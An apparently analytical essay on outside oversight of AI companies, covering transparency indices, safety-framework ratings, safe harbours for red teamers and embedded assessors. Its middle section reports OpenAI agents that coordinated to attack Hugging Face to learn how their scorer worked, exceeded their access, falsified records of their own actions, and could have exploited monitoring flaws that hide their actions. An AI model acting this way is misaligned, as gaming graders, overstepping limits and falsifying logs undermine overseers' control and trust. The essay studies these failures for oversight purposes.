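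The Bloomberg columnist wants the government to give AISI real authority, since a public body's tests could lead directly to enforcement. But companies may share less with a body that can punish them. They have reasons to be open now, because AISI finds flaws in their models for free and can't fine them for those flaws. Britain could leave testing to AISI and give another regulator the power to act on its most serious findings, but companies would soon learn that AISI was passing those findings on, and might still share less.

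Narayan said in October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, the legal change he announced would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. It would not oblige a developer to give AISI a model. Even a law that did so might not have helped in September, because American companies would have had to choose between obeying it and complying with a request from the White House.

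## Stanford's transparency index and testing without a company's invitation

AISI can test a new model only if the company agrees to hand it over. University researchers don't need the company's agreement to grade what it publishes, or to open an ordinary account and try to make the model fail. Grading carries little legal risk, but it covers only what companies choose to disclose. Testing can reveal problems that the company missed, but the company may close the researcher's account.

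Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the best-known grading exercise, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. "Foundation model" is an academic term for roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write both the EU Code and the California report.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles reports of flaws. Because each indicator counts equally, a company gains as much from publishing an organisation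 chart as from publishing the results of risk tests.

The team asks each company to complete a report on its flagship model. If an important company refuses, the team may compile a report from public documents and score that instead, as it did for six of the 13 companies in 2025. Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores.

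The company then sees its draft scores and has a week to give a first response, which often leads to long email exchanges and meetings. In 2025 companies clarified or corrected about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by nearly ten points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Letting companies reply makes the scores more accurate but favours those with staff to spare for the correspondence.

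For the six companies that supplied no report, the team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for evidence. On 8 to 17 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed, and on 4 to 16 it missed information that people had found. Anthropic was one of the six, so its own model helped gather evidence about it, though the researchers reviewed everything the agent found. A short-staffed supervisor could use such a tool but would still need experts to discard material that only looked relevant.

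### One answer, two scores

The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) shows how the team scored Indicator 50, which covers outside evaluators. To earn the point, a company must name the independent bodies that evaluated its model before release. It must also disclose the terms, such as who controls publication, and any payment between the parties.

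In its answer, OpenAI described giving outside assessors and the American and British government institutes early access to its o3 model. In its supporting evidence, it named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI scored 0 because it left out the terms and the money. It gave the same answer for the next indicator, which covers the parties the company contracted to evaluate risks, and scored 1.

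The zero on indicator 50 is useful to a supervisor because the missing details are close to those that the California group wanted companies to publish and that SB 53 left out. But a company that named no evaluators would also score 0, so anyone using the index to prepare questions for a company needs to read the written justifications as well as the total.

A company can also earn a point for disclosing fairly little. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned one for listing how it acquires training data: from public web pages, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors, users who had opted in and data it generated itself. The list doesn't show how much data came from each source.

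### The scores since 2023

The latest scores are from December 2025. The table leaves out AI21 Labs, which scored 66 that year, and the image company Midjourney, which scored 14.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
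| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 17-point fall in the average overstates the drop in companies' disclosure. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others harder. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The mix of companies also changed.

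Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training dataset. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The leading companies disclose least about some of what the AI Office most needs to know. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, published how much compute they used in the final training run.

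No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so this omission weakens nearly every published result.

### A company can be open about an unsafe model

The index measures disclosure, so a company can score well even if its product is dangerous. To earn the point for risk evaluation, a company must report precise results, but the results don't have to be good. A company whose model gave detailed help with every biological-weapons question in a test could earn the point by publishing that result.

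Companies can also earn points by admitting that they lack something. A company that says it has no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) scores the same on that indicator as one with a generous scheme. This is a fair way to measure openness, but a supervisor would be wrong to treat the total score as a measure of safety.

The team also cannot look inside a company to check what it reports. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because these companies supplied information that outsiders could not find, though less open companies may also be less likely to take part.

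### Rating safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) came closer to rating safety practice. In it, researchers from the non-profit SaferAI graded 12 companies' safety frameworks, which are policies on catastrophic risk of the kind that SB 53 now requires from large developers.

The team used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and the criteria within a group have different weights. The marks run from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100% for an exemplary approach. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups:

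(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion would score 54%. This may be the study's most useful number for regulators, because they could ask a company to make promises that its competitors had already made.

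All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. For loss of control, they typically described research directions rather than safeguards they would use, which looks worse after the break-ins of summer 2026.

A low score does not show that a company is unsafe. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with excellent security and a thin policy document would do badly. They also took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. Phrases such as "may consider" cost marks even if the company always does what it says it may do. This helps explain why Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which also covers current harms and information sharing,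 gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. (A newer edition came out in July 2026.)

A company can also get a good mark for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to stop anything. And it can break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. An earlier draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model came out, omitted them.

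SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 marks, so others can check whether the marking was generous. Anthropic's framework came first, but the company has since replaced it.

These ratings could still be useful alongside SB 53, since its penalties for broken promises may tempt companies to promise less. A public rating that takes marks off for vague promises gives them a reason to be specific, although a poor mark is a much weaker incentive than a million-dollar penalty.

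### Have supervisors used the scores?

Stanford researchers began this kind of work before the index existed. In June 2023 Bommasani, Klyman and two colleagues published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* They gave ten providers up to four points on each of 12 requirements from the European Parliament's draft that they could check from public information, for a maximum of 48. Only one provider reached three-quarters of the maximum, and three, including Anthropic, scored less than a quarter. European legislators were still negotiating the law, so the results showed them which duties companies were far from meeting.

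The first edition of the index followed in October 2023. Wan and colleagues, who are part of the index team, claim that it was incorporated into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. The Parliament's draft of the AI Act already included transparency duties by June 2023, so the index can at most have shaped later versions. Showing which passages came from the index would require a comparison of drafts or evidence from the negotiators.

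The regulator has also influenced the index. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the AI Office's template for that summary. They expect scores on training data to improve as a result. The Office could then use the index to see which companies' summaries were less detailed than their competitors', without building a comparison itself.

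Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 gives any rating a legal role, and no supervisor appears to have publicly cited a low score as its reason for acting against a company. A careful supervisor probably wouldn't, since a company could easily challenge a decision based on a voluntary questionnaire. A low score on a particular indicator is more useful as a reason to ask the company about that topic.

### Testing a model uninvited

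A researcher who opens an ordinary account to test a model accepts the company's terms of service. These often forbid attempts to get round safeguards or reverse-engineer the model, which is roughly what a red team does. For example, a doctoral student testing whether a chatbot will help plan an attack on a hospital's computers might send it several hundred variations of the same request. The company's automated filters cannot distinguish her requests from a criminal's, and may close her account halfway through the study.

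Companies have closed the accounts of people who exposed problems. Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that Midjourney's image model produced close copies of scenes from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that Midjourney then banned him.

Lawsuits are less likely but more frightening. In the United States a company could sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under that act. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover a study of, for example, whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, because that isn't obviously security research. A university's lawyers may advise against such a project even if no company has ever threatened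 anyone over one.

### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT, who also works on the index, and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow company rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them for this work, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts for it. They also suggested that companies could let trusted bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and that researchers who lost an account should have a fair way to appeal.

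The student in the example would need both protections, because losing her account could stop her testing, and so could her university's fear of a lawsuit.

A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group proposed a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would use a standard report identifying the system and explaining how to reproduce the problem. Companies would run disclosure programmes that covered more than ordinary security bugs. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose models might share the flaw. At present, the student might send her finding to one company while the same prompt continued to work on four other companies' models.

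Companies have adopted parts of this. In its 2025 answers to the index, OpenAI described a bug bounty under which it promises not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. But the scheme excludes jailbreak prompts, which get round a model's safeguards and are what many safety researchers study. Stanford CRFM noted that it was unclear whether the safe harbour covered flaws in the model but still gave OpenAI the point, which OpenAI would also have earned by stating that it had no such policy.

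Researchers in OpenAI's scheme must also keep their findings confidential until the company authorises publication. A researcher who wants the legal protection must therefore let the company decide when anyone else hears of the problem. The EU Code's limit on such delays would not help an uninvited tester, because it applies only to evaluators the company has admitted.

Anthropic has a disclosure policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities. It also runs bug bounties that cover the classifiers guarding its models, and has an email address for reporting jailbreaks. These channels give researchers somewhere to send findings, but don't guarantee that their accounts will stay open. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven of the index's indicators on monitoring after release, including those on safe harbours and reporting flaws.

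Legislators have done less. SB 53 neither protects researchers nor creates a system for sharing flaw reports, and the EU AI Act has no general safe harbour either. The nearest thing to a coordination centre may be a 2025 agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It was not designed to let outside researchers file reports and track them.

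### What online platforms must give researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives European researchers a legal right to some data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It applies to an AI company only if the company runs such a service.

To see data that isn't public, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher" for a particular project. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge what the platform is doing about them.

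The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, decides whether to approve the project. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A platform that asks for a change must suggest another way to meet the researcher's need, and the coordinator decides whether to accept it.

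The Commission's detailed rules for this part of the law took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than a year and a half after the act began to apply in full. Article 40 separately gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform, and companies have resisted even that. In October 2025 the Commission found provisionally that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

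A similar right for AI models could divide roles the same way, with the researcher proposing a project, a public body deciding whether it is worthwhile and safe, and the company having a limited right to object. This would suit access to incident records and data on how people use a model. According to Wan and colleagues, no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, though Anthropic has released findings from a million consumer conversations.

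Such a right would be less suited to testing. A social-media researcher mostly wants records of what has already happened, whereas an AI evaluator needs to run new experiments, sometimes with the safeguards off. This takes computing power and engineering help from the company, and the access could be dangerous. Leaked posts may violate people's privacy, but a leaked model without safeguards could help someone attack a power station. Whoever approved the projects would need to understand model evaluation, and the AI Office is already short of people who do.

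### What the companies object to

Companies give three main reasons for withholding information or restricting tests: trade secrets, misuse and the amount of work.

Google makes the most detailed case on trade secrets. It told the index team that a competitor could combine its compute figure with other disclosures to work out how Google builds its models. A rival that also knew the number of training tokens could indeed estimate a model's size with the usual compute formula.

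Anthropic used the same general statement about competition and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. This is less persuasive, because disclosing some of the 27 would probably help a rival less than disclosing others.

The researchers can reply that IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model and is still in business, but IBM probably has fewer secrets worth copying than a company building one of the most capable models. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million. A better answer is for companies to give sensitive numbers to a supervisor in confidence. The trade-secrets objection is much weaker against disclosure to the AI Office than against a public index, provided the Office can keep the numbers safe.

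On misuse, Google argued that details of its training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. Companies also have good reason to want time to fix a working jailbreak before it appears on the internet. Researchers don't need to publish it immediately, and the flaw-reporting proposal would have them tell the affected companies first. Researchers also argue that terms of service mainly deter people who respect them, since someone who wants to build malware will open another account.

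Openness about security doesn't have to help attackers, either. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn that point. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

The complaint about workload has some merit. One company declined to take part in the index because its team was too busy, and badly written reports of flaws that don't exist waste engineers' time. The index team responded by asking for only the five largest data sources instead of all of them, and by accepting "we do not have this information" as an answer to some questions if the company names whoever does. A standard form for flaw reports should also save time, but a company that welcomed outside testers would still have to pay people to read their reports.

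## METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved and see records that testers could not have obtained without an invitation. OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July, and the investigators arrived that evening. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit "embedded assessors", external evaluators who work inside a company for a period with access to non-public information.

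### Six days on the premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits to OpenAI, totaling six days on site. OpenAI had planned only the first visit but invited the investigators back as they kept finding gaps in the data.

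The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last one. METR had published a longer list the day before, and the agreement left out its hardest questions, such as whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. METR thought investigating the whole list could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

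By the last visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

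METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. METR has about $71 million in funding, so it could probably have paid for this itself. Losing OpenAI's permission to come back would be a much bigger problem for METR than having to pay for the models.

### Testing whether the records were complete

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, and then about 200 more. The investigators said in their first draft that they didn't know how much this selection left out.

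On the second visit they found a way to estimate it. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of them:

3 ÷ 15 = 20%

OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%. By any of these estimates, the investigators had so far seen only a minority of what the agents did during the attack.

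OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators took a new sample of 100 messages and looked for each one in the transcripts. For 93 of them, they found the exact point where an agent wrote the message, and they believe agents in the set wrote six more. The true share could be a few points lower than in this sample, and many transcripts were missing small parts, but the investigators now had nearly all of the relevant activity.

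A supervisor could copy this method without knowing much about a company's systems. It would need one nearly complete log, and could then check whether a sample of events from that log also appears in the company's other records. The AI Office could apply the method to the incident files it requests from providers.

### What the outsiders added to OpenAI's account

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

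The agents also deliberately falsified records of their own actions in over 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. This is still a concern for any supervisor who plans to reconstruct incidents from a company's logs.

OpenAI gave its own explanation of the incident in a technical report and a summary. The technical report has 37 pages and the outside investigators' report has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees with the investigators on the main events but doesn't give the number of agents or mention the falsified records. It also calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary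 driver of the incident, though it later describes their reasoning about the scorer.

That difference in emphasis affects what a company should fix. Hiding the answers better might be enough if agents attack only to get them, but these agents mostly had the answers already and kept attacking to find out how OpenAI would grade them.

OpenAI's documents cover much that the outside investigators did not examine. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI's technical report says that on 27 June a security alert led staff to the test responsible, and the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. OpenAI deserves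 some credit for publishing them, but the outside investigators did not assess how it had handled them.

### What they could not check

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out. Having another company's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

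OpenAI also claims that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. If true, this is probably the most reassuring claim in its account, but the investigators' remit did not cover how well safeguards worked. OpenAI had engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but it does not say whether CrowdStrike checked this one.

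In a separate review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their findings don't disprove OpenAI's claim, because they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July and OpenAI was already expanding it, but the vulnerabilities they found are a good reason to have an outsider test that claim.

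### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. It also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that were not disclosed in the text, and they stated that it had not.

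The terms for the monitoring review were more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expect more openness in the future.

METR admits that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators again. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

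The criticism goes a little too far. OpenAI gave the investigators much more data after they wrote that their evidence was incomplete, and the published report is unflattering. But the reader was right that the company had more power than the investigators. It set the dates the investigation would cover, had a say in every question, and can decline to invite the same people after the next incident.

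### The promises of September

Anthropic tried this before OpenAI did. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September by promising "employee level" access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning than for a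 security flaw.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that appointed a lenient auditor would therefore face embarrassment at most. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, legally requires a yearly audit.

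### Two proposals for doing it properly

Jacob Charnock, of the research group GovAI, and seven co-authors published their paper in the same month as the promises. The co-authors include Stephen Casper of the Harvard Kennedy School and Anka Reuel of Stanford. Charnock also led the earlier paper that proposed three levels of access for evaluators.

They argue that testing a finished model from outside misses the risks that arise when a company uses AI for its own research. They would have assessors start by examining whether the company notices when its agents misbehave, whether the agents can get round the limits on what they may do, and whether models stay aligned throughout their development. They point out that nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have inspectors on site.

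The assessors would see what an employee doing similar work can see. If the company refused a request, it would have to give a specific reason. Charnock and colleagues accept that assessors may come across trade secrets by accident, and they suggest supervising assessors' visits, restricting what they can take away and limiting when they may work for a competitor.

Charnock and colleagues also propose that a named senior employee be accountable for dealing with the findings, and that the company publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, the most serious concerns would go to a government body, though they suggest adding this last step as the practice matures.

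Waiting to add that step seems a mistake. California's SB 53 would not protect an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement, so the assessor needs to know in advance whether they may tell the state about something alarming. In Europe, officials would know that the assessor's private report exists and roughly what it covers, so the AI Office could ask the provider for it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in January before any of the incidents, proposed a more ambitious plan. Auditors would regularly examine a company's safety and security as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

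The plan has four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. The Hugging Face investigation was nowhere near the fourth level, since the investigators repeatedly had to write that OpenAI had "stated" or "attested" something.

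| | Hugging Face investigation | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Monitoring, controls on agents, and alignment | The whole company |
| Time | Six days on site | Continuous | Regular deep reviews, extra ones after major changes, and automated checks |
| Access | Records OpenAI supplied, and nine researchers | The same as comparable employees | Depends on the level of assurance |
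| Publication | One report, from which OpenAI could cut non-public details | A detailed report at least quarterly, with a narrow right to cut | A standard report, possibly shortened for the public |
| Who receives serious findings | OpenAI | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | The board, executives and in some cases regulators |

The weakest point of the audit plan is how auditors would be paid. The plan has 48 authors, 13 of them at universities, including Reuel and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. They worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and they call for an urgent search for other ways to pay. In the meantime, they would make auditors disclose their financial ties, require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry in either direction, and create a body to audit the auditors. These measures would not fund the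 audits, and although METR can afford to refuse fees, most evaluators probably cannot.

### The dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

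Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

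The Wall Street Journal's original report, which the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, attributed the dismissals to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedded assessors.

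Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share. OpenAI's denial and the researchers' account could both be true, because a company can punish someone for what they told an evaluator without objecting to their opinions on safety. Companies do have a real worry, reported by Reuters, that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals.

Whatever the truth, the affair could make embedded assessment harder. The investigators at OpenAI relied on employees to explain how the company had assembled its datasets, and the next employee in Korbak's position may prefer to say as little as possible. An agreement between a company and an assessor should therefore state in writing what employees may disclose and protect those who stay within those limits.

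### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would instead use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will conduct two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, one of alignment and one of monitoring. Apollo will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings. Goodfire's work sounds closer to technical help than to oversight.

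Depending on the task, the assessors may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. This is much more access than the Hugging Face investigators had in their first week. But OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs, whereas Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors whatever they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restricted than Altman had promised.

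Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint, though he thinks OpenAI chose good partners. He notes that the company linked the programme to the White House accord rather than to Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He thinks nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. That may be true legally, but California sued the company the same week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

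Each of the four will study a particular technical question, and even their combined work would not show whether OpenAI as a whole is managing its risks well. So none of them is an auditor in the sense Brundage and colleagues mean.

### Why not a university?

Speed is probably the simplest explanation for why OpenAI turned to non-profits in July. It reached an agreement with METR and Redwood and had the investigators in the building the same day. A university's lawyers might have needed weeks just to settle who owned the results. METR also had people who could drop other work and already knew how to study long records of AI agents' behaviour. Even a professor who was free in August would be unlikely to have a whole team ready.

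Publication is a deeper problem because academics normally decide what they publish. A doctoral student who had spent the summer on the monitoring review could not have put the resulting 61-page report in her thesis.

Security is less of a concern with embedded assessors than when a university has to hold a model's weights itself, because embedded assessors work on the company's premises. In the monitoring review, they used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. Embedded work is therefore one of the more realistic ways for academics to see a company's most sensitive material.

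Some useful work needs no access to a company. A university group would be well suited, for example, to finding and removing the impossible tasks in a test, or to giving agents a safe way to report them. The code for ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking, is in a Berkeley research group's public repository. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

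Universities could also test how reliably AI systems review other AI systems' records. A university lab could plant known acts of sabotage in a few hundred transcripts, count how many each openly available model misses or judges acceptable, and publish everything. The next investigators would then know which model to use and roughly how many errors to expect.

Academics working inside a company would probably do best as members of another organization's team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A statistician from Stanford or Berkeley could have joined the METR team for two days to design the sampling test, and the team might have found out on its first visit how much was missing.

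## Money, computing power and careers: how independent university experts are

A university would have paid the salary of a Stanford or Berkeley statistician who joined METR's team at OpenAI. But academics who study AI also need research grants, support for their students and a lot of computing power, and technology companies provide some of each.

### Counting the ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined whether computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding the study could establish, 77 (52%) had received one. The share was 56% at Stanford and 40% at Berkeley. The overall share rose to 84% when the study also counted company-funded doctorates, internships, consulting and past jobs.

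Another 118 professors published too little about their funding to be classified. The share of all 267 professors with company grants could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had them, to 73%, if all did. The data also predate Anthropic's founding.

Other studies of researchers' ties to industry counted different things. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) covers professors who published at ACL 2022, a leading conference on language technology. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of AI conference papers for mentions of company funding. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied the neighbouring field of social media research, but they also compared the ties they found with those authors had disclosed.

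| Study | Sample | What counted as a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
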